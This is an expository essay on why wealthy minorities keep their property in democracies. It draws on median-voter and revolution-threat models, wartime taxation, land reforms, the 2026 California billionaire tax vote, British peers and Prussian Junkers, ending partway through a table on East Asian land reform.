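Oman's rulers shared oil income with people whose work they hardly needed, apparently because they feared a revolt. Property owners may be safe for a similar reason. On this view, a minority keeps its property as long as it has enough votes, arms, money or allies that seizing the property would do the rulers more harm than good. Being useful protects a minority only if it gives the minority leverage over the rulers. An idle landlord with a seat in parliament and friends in the army should be safer than a busy trader with neither.

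The spread of the vote is a test of this view because it moved legal power from property owners to people with little property, without making the owners any less useful. If votes decide who keeps what, owners should have lost heavily soon afterwards. But *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes de jure power, which the law confers, from de facto power, which comes from things like lobbying, armed followers or control of the local police. A rich minority can lose most of its de jure power and still have plenty of de facto power.

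### How much a voting majority would take

The standard prediction comes from a model that the economists Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard published in 1981. In the model, everyone pays the same share of income in tax, and the state divides the revenue equally. Poorer voters want a higher tax rate than richer voters do, so the median voter, whose income is in the middle of the ranking, decides the rate. A higher rate than this voter wants would lose the votes of the richer half of the electorate, and a lower one would lose those of the poorer half.

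Taxes also waste income, because people work less or hide what they earn. Suppose the waste is *t*²/2 of mean income *m*. A voter who earns *y* then ends up with

(1 − *t*)*y* + *tm* − (*t*²/2)*m*.

When the tax rate *t* rises slightly, the voter pays more in proportion to their own income *y* and receives more in proportion to mean income *m*, minus *tm* lost to extra waste. The voter stops gaining when *m* − *tm* = *y*, so their preferred rate is *t* = 1 − *y*/*m*. A median voter with 70 per cent of mean income wants a 30 per cent tax. The table shows the effects of different rates if mean income were 100.

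| Tax rate | Payment to each person | Median voter's final income (70 before tax) | Rich owner's final income (1,000 before tax) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 70 | 1,000 |
| 30% | 25.5 | 74.5 | 725.5 |
| 60% | 42 | 70 | 442 |
| 100% | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Even in this simple model, a selfish majority stops well short of confiscation, because taking everything would leave the median voter poorer than having no tax at all.

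The voter stops short of taking everything only because taxation is wasteful. If it wasted only three tenths as much, the same voter would want a rate of 100 per cent. Land may be closer to that case than most property, because fields do not shrink or move abroad when the state taxes the rent. A median voter with no income would want to take everything even at the original level of waste, since he would pay none of the tax.

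The median voter in a more unequal society does not always want higher taxes, either. Acemoglu and colleagues compare a society whose three equally sized groups earn 2, 3 and 7 with one whose groups earn 0, 4 and 8. Mean income is 4 in both. With the waste from taxation assumed here, the median voter in the first society wants a 25 per cent tax. In the second, the median voter earns the mean and so wants no tax, although the top third receives two thirds of all income.

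### Why elites extended the vote

If voting majorities raise taxes, it is puzzling that elites gave them the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that elites did so because they feared revolution and could not make other promises believable.

An example with invented numbers shows how their model works. Suppose four fifths of the people earn 50 a year and the rich fifth earn 300, so the mean is 100. The state can tax incomes at up to 30 per cent, because above that people switch to work it cannot tax. The maximum tax, shared equally among everyone, raises a poor person's income to 65 and cuts a rich person's to 240. A revolution would take everything from the rich but destroy 56 per cent of the country's capital, leaving each poor person with 55. The poor would therefore prefer a revolution to staying at 50, but not to receiving 65.

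The elite could offer the poor the extra 15 while the crowds are in the streets, but once the crowds go home, nothing forces the elite to keep paying, and the poor know this. Suppose a revolt could succeed in only one year in ten, and the poor value next year's income at 95 per cent of this year's. Payments that come only in those years are worth as much to them as a steady income of about 52. That is less than 55, so they revolt. Giving them the vote solves the problem because it lets them set the tax in quiet years too. The rich lose a fifth of their income under democracy, but a revolution would have cost them everything.

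The model also makes an odd prediction, which is that a better organised working class may be less likely to get the vote. If a revolt could succeed every other year, occasional payments would be worth about 58 a year, and the elite could keep power by making them. In this example, the elite has to extend the vote only when the danger comes in fewer than about three years in ten. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why imperial Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe, built a welfare state but put off real democracy until 1919. (Acemoglu and Robinson posted a correction to the paper in 2018, though anyone can check the arithmetic of this example by hand.)

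British politicians' statements fit the model. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the electoral reform of 1831, told parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." That reform followed years of riots, and the next, in 1867, came a year after riots in Hyde Park. The concessions were gradual. The Reform Act of 1832 left 813,000 people with the vote and some 23 million without it. The 1867 reform raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million, and another in 1884 doubled it.

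Taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to about 19 per cent in 1927. The Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 for perfect equality to 1, fell from 0.627 in 1871 to 0.443 in 1901. The tax figures span the First World War, so voting can't explain the whole increase. Acemoglu and Robinson also accept that other forces played a part, including changing values, parties looking for new supporters and pressure from the middle class, but they consider fear of revolution the main cause in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden.

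### Taxes rose, but inequality did not clearly fall

Acemoglu and colleagues tested the prediction more widely by classifying 184 countries as democratic or undemocratic in every year from 1960 to 2010. They compared countries that switched between the two with countries that did not, allowing for lasting differences between countries and for changes that affected all countries at once. Their main tax estimates use 92 switches into or out of democracy.

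Democracy raised tax revenue as a share of GDP by about 16 per cent in the long run, with most estimates between 15 and 26 per cent. The increase was roughly 2.4 percentage points of GDP, so a country that had collected 16 per cent of its GDP in tax would collect about 18.5 per cent. The effect built up slowly and peaked around fifteen years after the change of regime. There is some evidence that taxes were not already rising unusually before the change.

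The effect on inequality was much less clear. In one estimate, the Gini coefficient after taxes and transfers fell by about 3 points out of 100 in the long run, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Other estimates were smaller. Acemoglu and colleagues think poor data may partly explain the unclear results.

They do not claim to have isolated the effect of democracy from everything else that was changing. Total tax revenue is also a poor measure of what happened to the rich, because it counts a sales tax on bread the same way as a tax on estates. Still, inequality did not fall sharply, as it probably would have if new voting majorities had regularly confiscated large fortunes.

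### Mass war did more than the vote

Inheritance taxes are a better test of how majorities treat idle owners, since an heir need not have worked for the money. In *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, the political scientists Scheve and Stasavage collected inheritance tax rates from 1816 to 2000 and compared how they changed in countries that extended the vote or mobilised large armies with how they changed elsewhere. They found little evidence that a wider vote led to heavy inheritance taxes and very strong evidence that mass mobilisation for war did.

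The same pattern shows up in income tax. Michigan Radio quotes their figures for the highest tax rates around the First World War:

| Country | Earlier top rate | Later top rate |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 7% at the start of the war | 77% by the end |
| Canada | 21.9% in 1917 | 72.5% by 1920 |
| France | 2% in 1915 | 50% by 1919 |

Top rates rose less in neutral countries and in those that mobilised fewer troops. Governments at war needed money, but they could have raised it from everyone. Scheve and Stasavage think an argument about fairness made the difference. *Why might governments tax the rich* argues that if the state asks others to make a sacrifice that the rich do not share, taxing the rich can compensate for it. This was hard to rebut when young men were risking their lives and factory owners were profiting from war orders. Scheve and Stasavage also expect the argument to be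 most persuasive in democracies, where people think the state should treat citizens as equals. So the vote may have mattered after all, but only in combination with conscription.

Another explanation for wartime taxes on the rich is that ordinary people gain bargaining power when the state needs millions of them to fight. In *War, inequality, and taxation*, Dorr and Shin (2020) describe a conflict in which poor conscripts demand higher taxes on the rich, while the rich want lower taxes because they expect the war to destroy some of their wealth. Using data from up to 18 countries, they find that mass war raised the tax burden on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it. This finding fits an explanation based on political power better than one based on fairness alone.

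Acemoglu and colleagues found no effect of war on tax revenue after 1960. The two results are compatible, because few of the later wars involved mobilisation on the scale of 1914 or 1939, and total revenue is different from the top rate. *Taxation as Compensation*, a review of Scheve and Stasavage's book in the New Rambler Review, reports their prediction that taxes on the rich will rise again only if reformers find a compensation argument that works in peacetime.

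### Dictators took more land

Albertus (2015), in *Autocracy and Redistribution*, finds from worldwide data going back to 1900 that land redistribution was more common under dictatorship than under democracy. This is surprising because land should be the hardest property to defend in a democracy, since it is visible and immovable, and most voters in a farming country would like more of it. In the book's introduction, Albertus goes further and says that democracy has rarely threatened landowners and has quite often saved them.

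Albertus explains land redistribution by conflict within the elite. In a chapter on Latin America, he expects redistribution when the rulers have split from the landowners and few institutions can block them. A general who came to power without the landlords' help may see them as rivals, and he has no independent court or senate in his way. An elected government has to get its law past both. Pressure from peasants makes redistribution more likely, but Albertus thinks this pressure seldom brings it about directly. More often it influences who gets land once the rulers have decided to take some.

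Davies, Mehlum and colleagues (2022), in *On the Political Economy of Autocratic Land Reform*, report Albertus's estimate that Latin American states expropriated and redistributed 128 million hectares between 1930 and 2008. They also explain why a dictator might prefer taking land to taxing it. Democracies mostly redistribute income and leave the ownership of assets alone. Supporters who receive land from a dictator therefore have a reason to keep him in power, because the land would be worth less to them under democracy, when a majority could tax what it earns.

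A dictator following this logic need not help the poor. In the model, he may give the land to people who are already rich, and landholding can become more unequal than before. In Zimbabwe, support for the ruling party rose by more than the median in about 90 per cent of the wards where the state redistributed over a quarter of the land. Redistribution may have won the party votes, or the party may have redistributed land in places that were already turning towards it. Either way, the landowners' fate depended heavily on what the rulers stood to gain.

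Bhattacharya, Mitra and Ulubasoglu (2019), in *The political economy of land reform enactments*, catalogued 372 major land reform laws in 165 countries between 1900 and 2010. They found that transitions to democracy made reforms intended to help the poor more likely, which seems to contradict Albertus. But they counted laws, and a law that promises land to the poor may transfer very little of it. Their finding is also about transitions, and a country may pass such a law in its first years of democracy and none in the next thirty.

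Bagnall's doctoral thesis, *Land Reform and Political Change in the Postcolonial World* (2025), helps to reconcile the two. It covers 123 reforms in 101 developing countries from 1945 to 2020. In 86, the state relied mainly on the market, with voluntary transfers and protection for property rights. The other 37 involved expropriation, collective farms or allocation of land by officials. The market reforms were associated with democracy and with conditions set by aid donors, while the state-run reforms were concentrated in authoritarian countries. It seems that democracies do reform land but are more likely to use methods that leave the owner with a say or a payment.

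### Why majorities took so little

One reason is that outvoted elites can regain influence. Acemoglu and colleagues use a model in which the rich can pay to control policy after the vote spreads, and do so whenever this costs less than the extra tax they expect. The rich may lobby, fund every serious party or control the local police. In the Indian state of Maharashtra, landlords still influence how their workers vote, and policy favours landlords more where they own more of the land. When Italy greatly expanded its electorate in 1912, the parties in parliament hardly changed.

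The rich can also stop the state from collecting a tax that the majority has set. In *Fiscal Capacity and Inequality*, Hollenbach and Silva studied more than 5,500 Brazilian municipalities, which levy their own tax on urban property. More unequal municipalities collected less, although the simple voting model predicts higher taxes there. They were also less likely to apply for federal grants to improve their tax offices. Councillors have to approve new property valuations, which gives wealthy residents an easy way to apply pressure. By one estimate, only 60 per cent of Brazil's urban property was on the register. The statistics cannot prove that the rich caused these patterns, but a lack of money does not easily explain why more unequal municipalities were less likely to apply for grants.

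Middle-class interests have a more mixed effect. If the median voter belongs to the middle class, the state may tax both the rich and the poor and spend the proceeds on people in between, which helps explain why taxes can rise without much change in inequality. This doesn't necessarily protect the rich. In the earlier model, suppose the middle class is 60 per cent of the population, its members all earn 70 when the mean is 100, and they can keep the revenue for themselves. They then receive 42 per cent of all income before tax and want to tax everyone at 58 per cent, compared with 30 per cent if they had to share the revenue with everybody. In a summary for VoxEU, Acemoglu and colleagues concede that this theory can't explain American policy in recent decades, because the very rich pulled away from the middle class as well as from the poor.

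Middle-class voters are more likely to refrain from taxing the rich heavily when they hope to be rich one day and expect today's taxes to last until then. Other loyalties can also protect the rich. A poor Catholic may vote for a conservative Catholic party despite disliking its tax policy, and Chua suggested that racial divisions protect wealthy Americans in a similar way.

Constitutions also limit what a majority can do, and outgoing rulers have often written them. Augusto Pinochet's government imposed one on Chile before the return to democracy, partly to constrain later redistribution, according to research that Acemoglu and colleagues cite. Fear of a military coup can have a similar effect. In El Salvador, it led some voters to support the right-wing party ARENA, which kept redistribution off the agenda.

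Finally, majorities restrain their taxes on the rich because they fear losing investment. When owners can move their money abroad, every tax becomes more wasteful for the people who stay, and in the model this lowers the rate that the median voter wants. Researchers have found such restraint in Sweden in 1992, in South Africa after apartheid and in several new Latin American democracies. The need for capital seems to have limited even wartime taxes. *War mobilization or war destruction?* finds that the demand to tax the rich had less effect in countries where the world wars had severely damaged factories and other capital, because governments there worried about rebuilding. The majority in those countries needed the owners' money, though not their work, and this gave the owners some protection.

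### California's vote on a billionaire tax

Several of these restraints were at work in November 2026, when Californians rejected Proposition 40, a one-time tax of 5 per cent on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion, mostly to pay for healthcare. Dolan and Iyer, in *California voters reject one-time wealth tax on billionaires*, put the number of people affected at around 250 and the expected revenue at $100 billion.

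According to WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback despite big wins*, 52 per cent of voters voted against the proposed billionaire tax. They also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans the state from introducing new taxes on financial assets. The legislature cannot override the ban, so only another popular vote can lift it.

Money clearly mattered. Opponents outspent supporters by ten to one, and one committee raised more than $333 million to defeat the tax. That was about a third of 1 per cent of what the tax was supposed to raise, so the campaign would have been a good investment even if it only slightly improved the odds. The largest donor was Google's co-founder Sergey Brin. Ynetnews' *The ‘Avengers’ won* reports that he gave $102 million out of a fortune of about $260 billion, on which a 5 per cent tax would be $13 billion. He had also moved his residence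 to Nevada before the date that decided who would owe the tax.

The spending explains only part of the defeat. Hindustan Times' *California Voters Reject Unprecedented Tax on Billionaires* reports that polls earlier in the year had shown modest support, which faded as the advertisements spread. The Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, also opposed the tax, as did the largest teachers' union and groups representing doctors and clinics. Opponents warned that billionaires would leave and the state would lose their income tax, and Brin's move made the warning more believable. The threat was serious because California depends heavily on taxing the rich.

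The same electorate indefinitely extended a higher tax on individual incomes above $371,000. Voters in Washington state upheld a 9.9 per cent tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado adopted a rate of 8.4 per cent above the same level. These results fit the distinction Davies and colleagues draw between democracies, which tax the income of the rich, and dictatorships, which take their wealth. The pattern may not last. The union behind Proposition 40 plans to try again in 2028, and a shift of about 2 per cent of voters would have changed the outcome of that measure.

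### Democracies that never happened

Democracies may seem to take little from the rich partly because of which countries became democratic. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that elites who expect heavy losses may block democracy. Suppose the elites of ten countries correctly expect a majority to take a tenth of their wealth, and the elites of ten others correctly expect to lose half. If only the first ten countries ever hold free elections, the average recorded loss will be 10 per cent, but it would have been 30 per cent if all twenty had held them.

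Comparing each country with its own past removes lasting differences between countries, but it does not fully solve this problem, because elites can also choose when to give way. They may wait until they have moved money abroad or written a constitution that protects them. The figures would then describe what majorities did to owners who had time to prepare. A minority that lost its power suddenly, with no chance to set terms, could fare much worse than the rich did in the average democracy.

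## Landed aristocracies in Britain and Prussia

British peers gave up their political power in stages between 1832 and 2026, and most of their heirs stayed rich. The Junkers, the noble landowners of eastern Prussia, kept much of their political power into the 1930s and lost nearly all their land after 1945. Both groups had once dominated the countryside. By the 1870s a quarter of England lay in estates of more than 10,000 acres, according to the economic historian Eric Jones. The Junkers had long run the farms, local courts and police in much of Prussia. Then railways and steamships brought cheap foreign grain to Europe, and farmland lost much of its value in both countries.

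English landlords did less work than the Junkers. They mostly let their land to tenant farmers and lived on the rent, while many Junkers managed their own estates with hired labourers, and their sons served as army officers. If being useful protected landowners, the Junkers should have fared better than the English landlords.

### Cheap grain and death duties

The market hurt British landowners before taxation did. English farmland lost almost two thirds of its value between the late nineteenth century and the early twentieth. Many landowners' farm incomes fell steeply in the fifteen or twenty years after 1878, sometimes by half.

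Voters made it hard to shield British landlords from the fall in grain prices. A tariff on imported grain would have raised the price of bread. The reform of 1867 had given the vote to many town workers, who had to buy their bread, and the secret ballot of 1872 stopped landlords from checking how their tenants voted. Farm labourers got the vote in 1884. Germany put a tariff on grain in 1879, while Britain kept free trade, so British landlords' losses came partly from politics as well as from the market.

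Heavier taxes began in 1894, when a Liberal government introduced estate duty, a tax on property left at death, with a top rate of 8 per cent on estates over £1 million. In 1909 the chancellor, David Lloyd George, proposed higher taxes on large incomes and estates, and new taxes on rising land values. The House of Lords rejected his budget, which led to two general elections in 1910. The peers accepted the Parliament Act of 1911 only after the government threatened to add hundreds of new members to the House. The act ended their power to block tax laws and let them only delay most others. The land value taxes raised little, and Parliament repealed them in 1920.

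Estate duty did far more harm. Its top rate was 20 per cent at the end of the First World War, 40 per cent from 1920, 65 per cent by 1941 and 80 per cent by 1950. Nearly all men and most women over 30 had gained the vote in 1918, but the doubling in 1920 was probably not the new voters' revenge, because a Conservative chancellor introduced it in a coalition that Conservatives dominated. The timing fits Scheve and Stasavage's finding that mass war did more than the vote to raise taxes on inheritance.

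How much an owner lost to each cause depended on what he owned. Suppose a fortune starts at 100. Land then falls to a third of its value, other investments keep theirs, and the state takes 40 per cent of what remains when the owner dies.

| Share of fortune in land | Lost to falling land prices | Lost to estate duty | Left to the heir |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 67 | 13 | 20 |
| Half | 33 | 27 | 40 |
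| None | 0 | 40 | 60 |

Families who owned only land lost more to the market than to taxation, while the reverse was true of families who had moved their money elsewhere. If each generation lasted thirty years, a family taxed at 40 per cent on every death would have to save enough to increase its fortune by 1.7 per cent a year to preserve it. At 80 per cent, the fortune would have to grow by 5.5 per cent a year. Few families living on rents could have saved that much, so they had a strong reason to avoid the tax.

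### The buyout of the Irish landlords

In Ireland, tenants did take over most of the landlords' estates, but the state paid for the land. Most landlords were Protestant and most tenants Catholic. During the Land War of 1879 to 1882, tenants withheld rent and shunned anyone who took over the farm of an evicted neighbour. Parliament responded in 1881 by letting courts set fair rents. When more men gained the vote in 1884, it helped Irish nationalists win most of the country's seats. Landlords could no longer set rents and could expect worse from a future Irish parliament, so many were willing to sell. Their tenants wanted to buy but had no money.

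The government lent tenants the money to buy their farms. Under the Ashbourne Act of 1885, a tenant could borrow the whole price. The Wyndham Act of 1903 was much more generous. Landlords received the price in cash plus a bonus of 12 per cent, and tenants repaid the loan with interest over 68½ years, paying 3.25 per cent of the amount borrowed each year.

For example, a farm let for £50 a year might sell for £1,000. The tenant then pays the state £32.50 a year, about a third less than his old rent, and his family will eventually own the farm outright. The landlord receives £1,120, including a £120 bonus from the state. If he invests it at 3.5 per cent, he earns about £39 a year, with no agent to pay and no unpaid rent to chase. Both could accept these terms because the state paid the bonus and could borrow much more cheaply than a small farmer.

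More than 300,000 tenants bought some 11.5 million of Ireland's 20 million acres before independence. Most of these sales were legally voluntary, although a landlord who refused to sell faced fixed rents and hostile tenants. In 1923 the new Irish state required the remaining tenanted land to be sold and paid for it in bonds.

Landlords who had taken cash did best. In 1932 Éamon de Valera's government stopped passing the farmers' repayments on to London. Britain retaliated with tariffs, then settled in 1938 for a single payment of £10 million, a small fraction of what was still owed, and British taxpayers bore the loss. Being paid did not keep the old landlord families physically safe, however. Republicans burned many of their country houses between 1920 and 1923.

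The terms owed much to politics. Conservative governments passed both the 1885 and the 1903 acts, and the House of Lords, where many Irish landlords had seats or relatives, could still block any law. Irish landlords sold while they had allies in Parliament. This is what Acemoglu and Robinson's account, in which elites make concessions to avoid worse outcomes, would predict.

### The land sales after 1918

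English landlords faced no such pressure to sell, but they sold a great deal of land after the First World War. In 1921 the Estates Gazette, a trade journal, announced that about a quarter of England and Wales had changed hands in four years. *England Changing Hands* points out that, if that was true, it was the largest transfer of land since Henry VIII dissolved the monasteries. The historian F. M. L. Thompson made the claim famous, and John Beckett and Michael Turner have since re-examined it.

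There are good reasons to doubt the figure of a quarter. *England Changing Hands* converts it into 6 to 8 million acres, which is only 16 to 21 per cent of the roughly 37 million acres in England and Wales, though closer to a quarter of the farmland. Any total of sales also counts land twice if a dealer buys an estate and resells it farm by farm. And land sold by one great estate sometimes joined another. *Survival of three large agricultural estates on the North Hampshire/South Berkshire border* describes owners who were still buying while others broke up their estates.

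Beckett also estimated that half of the large landowners in 1980 still held all or much of the core estate their families had owned a century earlier. This is compatible with heavy sales in 1919, because a family could sell its outlying farms and keep the house, the park and the best land.

Many of the sales were good business. By the 1920s farmland returned about 3 per cent a year, and stocks and bonds 7 or 8 per cent, so an owner who sold £100,000 of land and invested the proceeds could more than double his income. Early sellers also timed their sales well. During the war the government had guaranteed minimum prices for wheat and oats. Farmers Weekly's *How farming suffered post-WW1 from government's 'great betrayal'* describes how it withdrew this support in 1921 as the price of wheat halved. Land sales slumped, and tenants who had just bought their farms suffered the loss that their landlords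 had escaped. Estate duty must have forced some families to sell, but the total acreage sold does not distinguish them from families who sold by choice.

### What the peers left at death

*A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018* (Bond and Morton, 2024) measures the peers' wealth rather than their landholdings, using probate records, which give the value of the property a person leaves at death. Bond and Morton found records for 3,074 of the 4,014 hereditary peers who died between 1858 and 2018. The average estate was worth about £11.9 million in 2018 prices, and the median was above £1 million throughout.

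The average peer's wealth fell in absolute terms during the twentieth century, from over £20 million in the first decades to about £5 million later, according to The Conversation's *The British aristocracy*, which summarises the same research. The fall began with peers who inherited their titles from about 1922, decades after farm prices had collapsed, and wealth dropped sharply among those who inherited after estate duty doubled in 1920.

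Other rich people's share of Britain's wealth was falling at the same time. The richest 1 per cent owned about 70 per cent around 1900 and less than 20 per cent in the early 1980s. Bond and Morton's estimates imply that when the share of the richest 1 per cent fell by a tenth, peers' wealth fell by about 16 per cent relative to national income per head. They conclude that peers lost wealth because they were rich rather than because they were aristocrats.

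Bond and Morton also found no link between peers' wealth and the price of farmland, and infer that peers had moved money out of land before the farming depression. This finding is less secure because, to keep their figures consistent, they left out settled land, which was legally reserved for the next heirs. Great families held much of their land this way, so a fall in its value would show up in the figures only indirectly, through the income it brought in.

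The probate records also omit wealth in trusts and gifts made before death. Peers who died when tax rates were high left less, but Bond and Morton attribute this mostly to avoidance. The families were therefore probably richer than the records suggest. Their wealth also varied widely, and only the richest peers shared in the recovery of recent decades.

### The last hereditary seats

The peers kept their hereditary seats after losing most of their power. In 1999 Tony Blair's government removed most of the roughly 750 hereditary members from the House of Lords but let 92 stay temporarily, to avoid what the Los Angeles Times' *Lords a-leaving* (2026) calls an aristocrats' rebellion. Parliament ended the remaining hereditary seats on 29 April 2026.

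Even this reform involved a negotiated concession. According to the House of Lords Library, 85 hereditary peers still sat in the chamber when the bill completed its final stages in March. The government gave 29 of them life peerages, which let them sit until they die or retire but do not pass to their children. The opposition had argued that it relied on the hereditary peers' experience.

The House of Lords still has many wealthy members. *From aristocracy to 'assetocracy'* (Macartney, 2026) reports that more than 260 peers have several shareholdings worth over £100,000 each, and that 14 appear on the Sunday Times Rich List. Most members are now life peers, so a rich person no longer needs a titled ancestor to sit there. Aristocrats who invest like other rich people may still benefit from having wealthy people in Parliament.

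### How the Junkers got help

The Junkers fought harder to keep land profitable. Bismarck's grain tariff of 1879 protected them under the empire. After the revolution of November 1918, Germany was a republic in which all adults could vote, and large estates were an obvious target. *Collapse and Rebirth* recounts that within days of the revolution, the settlement expert Max Sering was recommending a plan he had drawn up for the Baltic nobility in occupied Latvia. The state would take a third of the estates' land and settle small farmers on it. A law of 1919 required landowners' associations in districts with many large estates to offer up to a third of the estates' land for sale, but most estates survived the republic.

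The Junkers' access to power helped save them. In 1925 voters elected Paul von Hindenburg, a retired field marshal from a Junker family, as president. For his eightieth birthday in 1927, a Junker friend raised money, mainly from industrialists and the big landowners' lobby, to give him Neudeck, the old family estate that his sister-in-law could no longer afford to keep. Hindenburg now had an East Prussian estate himself. From 1930 the chancellor, Heinrich Brüning, governed largely through emergency decrees that needed Hindenburg's signature, so influence over him could matter more than a majority in parliament.

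Many of the estates were deep in debt, and grain prices were falling again. *Grenzlandpolitik im Westen 1926-1936* (Blaich, 1978) describes how the Eastern Aid programme (*Osthilfe*) grew out of subsidies for landowners and industry in the eastern provinces. Governments justified the payments by claiming that Poland threatened the region. The army's leaders agreed, because they wanted to prepare East Prussia for a Polish attack. At Hindenburg's urging, Brüning gradually turned national farm policy into a policy of Eastern Aid.

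Germany was a democracy at the time, and the majority was paying to support a small landed minority. High tariffs kept the price of bread grain far above the world price, and farmers in the west and south had to buy expensive fodder from the east. Some of the aid went to wealthy landowners who had no right to it, which caused a national scandal. The landowners complained that the aid was too small and that the government insisted on inspecting their accounts before paying.

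Brüning's government also planned to buy estates too indebted to save and divide them among settlers. Landowners denounced the plan to Hindenburg as "agrarian Bolshevism", and in May 1932 Brüning fell. Blaich attributes his fall to the quarrels over farm policy and thinks they hastened the end of the republic. Generals close to Hindenburg also wanted Brüning gone for their own reasons, so the quarrels were not the only cause of his fall.

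### The land reform of 1945

The Junkers had little influence over the next rulers of eastern Germany. *Expropriation without compensation*, by Ulrike Deutsch, explains that the Soviet military administration and the German Communist Party together designed a "democratic land reform". From September 1945 the reform took the land of everyone in the Soviet zone who owned more than 100 hectares and put it into a state pool, as the European Court of Human Rights later recorded. Smaller owners could also lose their farms if the authorities classed them as war criminals or active Nazis.

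The state took an estimated 3.3 million hectares, roughly a third of the zone's farmland. It also took the owners' houses, livestock and machinery, and paid them nothing. Officials ordered most families to leave, often with a few hours' notice, and commonly banned them from living in the same district. They interned some owners, a number of whom died in the camps.

The 100-hectare limit applied regardless of how well an owner farmed, what he had done under the Nazis or how much he owed. A man with 101 hectares lost everything, not just the hectare above the limit. Labourers, poor farmers and refugees received most of the land in small plots, but within fifteen years the East German government had pushed nearly all of them into collective farms.

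Many Junkers had owned estates even further east, in the parts of Prussia that Poland and the Soviet Union took over in 1945. These landowners lost their homes because they were German rather than because they owned estates. The new authorities expelled almost the whole German population, including the landless labourers who had worked on the estates.

### The heirs' claims after 1990

When Germany reunified in 1990, the dispossessed families hoped to recover their land. The two German governments had agreed that June to return, in principle, most property that the East German state had taken after 1949. But they had also agreed that seizures under Soviet occupation between 1945 and 1949 could not be reversed.

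The families challenged this before Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which ruled against them in 1991. The court accepted evidence from ministers and officials that the Soviet Union had made the exclusion a condition of reunification. Expatica's *Huge bill after land seizure ruling* notes that the former Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev later denied this. The court reconsidered the question in 1996 and decided that the government had been entitled to treat the seizures as irreversible, given the Soviet and East German positions.

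A 1994 law gave the families partial compensation. Officials generally took the property's official value in 1935, multiplied it by a set factor and then reduced the result. The reduction rose with the size of the claim, from 30 per cent on the portion between 10,000 and 20,000 marks to 95 per cent on anything above 3 million. The state paid in bonds redeemable only from 2004, almost sixty years after the seizures. Heirs could also apply to buy some farmland or forest on favourable terms, and they could recover movable property, although museums could keep works on public display for twenty years without paying.

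The Constitutional Court upheld this law in 2000, but it split four to four on the progressive cuts for property taken after 1949, which stood because of the tie. The four judges who opposed these cuts thought that owners of houses and other property of moderate value should receive at least half of their claims. None of the eight objected to the steep cuts for claims above 500,000 marks.

Seventy-one applicants then took their case to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which declared the claims inadmissible in *Von Maltzan and Others v. Germany* (2005). The judges reasoned that the human rights convention protects existing possessions and legitimate expectations of receiving property, and that the families had neither. They had lost the land half a century earlier, and no German law had promised them its full value. The judges also found that the Federal Republic was not responsible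 for what the Soviet occupiers had done.

The German state benefited from these rulings. According to Expatica, the state privatised most of the seized property, which also included banks and factories, and kept the proceeds. Some estimates put the property's total value as high as €50 billion.

### Votes, markets or conquest

German voters did not break up the estates in the roughly fourteen years between the revolution and Hitler. The market weakened the Junkers, but their creditors did not evict them as a class. That happened only when Germany was conquered. Land reforms in the western zones took far less land than in the Soviet zone and paid the owners for it. The comparison is imperfect because large estates were much rarer in the west, but it suggests that a landowner's fate depended on which army occupied his land.

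The owners' usefulness does not explain this contrast well. The Soviet zone was short of food in 1945, yet its rulers removed people who knew how to run large farms. They may have thought they needed the land but not its owners. But English landlords who left the farming to their tenants were even easier to replace, and most of them kept much of what they had. Millidge is right that both aristocracies lost their dominance as industry grew, but this relative decline does not explain why only the Junkers lost everything.

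The shared-property view fits Britain better. After 1911 the peers could not veto a tax, yet the House of Commons never seized their estates. Homeowners, farmers and investors relied on the same property law, and open confiscation would have alarmed many of them. In eastern Germany, the Soviet authorities and their Communist allies had no stake in private estates to protect. Reunification is harder for this view to explain, because a democracy that took property seriously refused to undo a confiscation. It refused partly because thousands of people had built their lives on the new arrangements. Respect for property can protect those who gained from a seizure once it has lasted long enough. The German government told the Strasbourg court that East Germany's freely elected parliament had also insisted on keeping the results of the land reform.

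Political power best explains the Junkers' end. They received subsidies while the president and the army supported them, and lost their land within months of the old state's collapse, although they were as useful as ever. Political power explains the British case only if it includes allies as well as offices and votes. Peers lost their veto, but Conservatives led or dominated most governments between the wars, and business owners also wanted limits on redistribution. Bond and Morton suggest that the peers joined the rest of the rich, while the Junkers' way of life stayed tied to land and grain. The Junkers therefore depended more on controlling the state, and their efforts to control it helped weaken the republic that had let them keep their estates.

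## Paid and unpaid land reform in East Asia and Latin America

The Soviet authorities in eastern Germany took estates without compensation. Governments outside the communist bloc usually promised to pay when they broke up large estates, but many landlords ended up with almost nothing. Their compensation depended on how the state calculated the price, what it paid with, how long it took to pay, and inflation in the meantime.

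### The terms in Japan, Taiwan and South Korea

Tenants in all three countries had traditionally given landlords about half of their rice crop as rent, and sometimes more. After Japan's defeat in 1945, the American occupation authorities ordered the Japanese government to give the people who worked the land a fairer share. *Land Reform in Japan* (Williamson, 1951) describes the resulting law of October 1946, which Williamson had worked on as deputy chief of the occupation's agriculture division. The state bought all the land of absentee landlords. A landlord who lived in the village could keep about one hectare of rented land, and an owner who farmed could generally keep three. The limits were higher on the northern island of Hokkaido.

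The Chinese Nationalists took over Taiwan from Japan in 1945 and retreated there in 1949 after losing the civil war on the mainland. *Land Reform in Taiwan, 1950-1961* (Kim and Wang 2024) describes a reform in three stages. The Nationalists capped rents in 1949, began selling public land to farmers on a large scale in 1951, and from 1953 bought landlords' larger holdings and sold them to the tenants.

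South Korea's land reform law took its final form in March 1950. The state bought farmland whose owners did not farm it, as well as most holdings above three hectares (Park 2013, *Land Reform in Korea*).

| | Japan, 1946–50 | Taiwan, 1949–53 | South Korea, 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | About 1 hectare of rented land, or 3 if the owner farmed | About 3 hectares of average paddy, or 6 of dry land | 3 hectares, which the owner had to farm |
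| Price | 40 times the official 1938 rent for paddy, 48 times for dry fields | 2.5 times the yearly crop | 1.5 times the yearly crop |
| Payment | 24-year bonds in yen, at 3.66% interest | 70% in crop-linked bonds over ten years, 30% in shares of state firms | Bonds stated in rice but paid in cash over five years |
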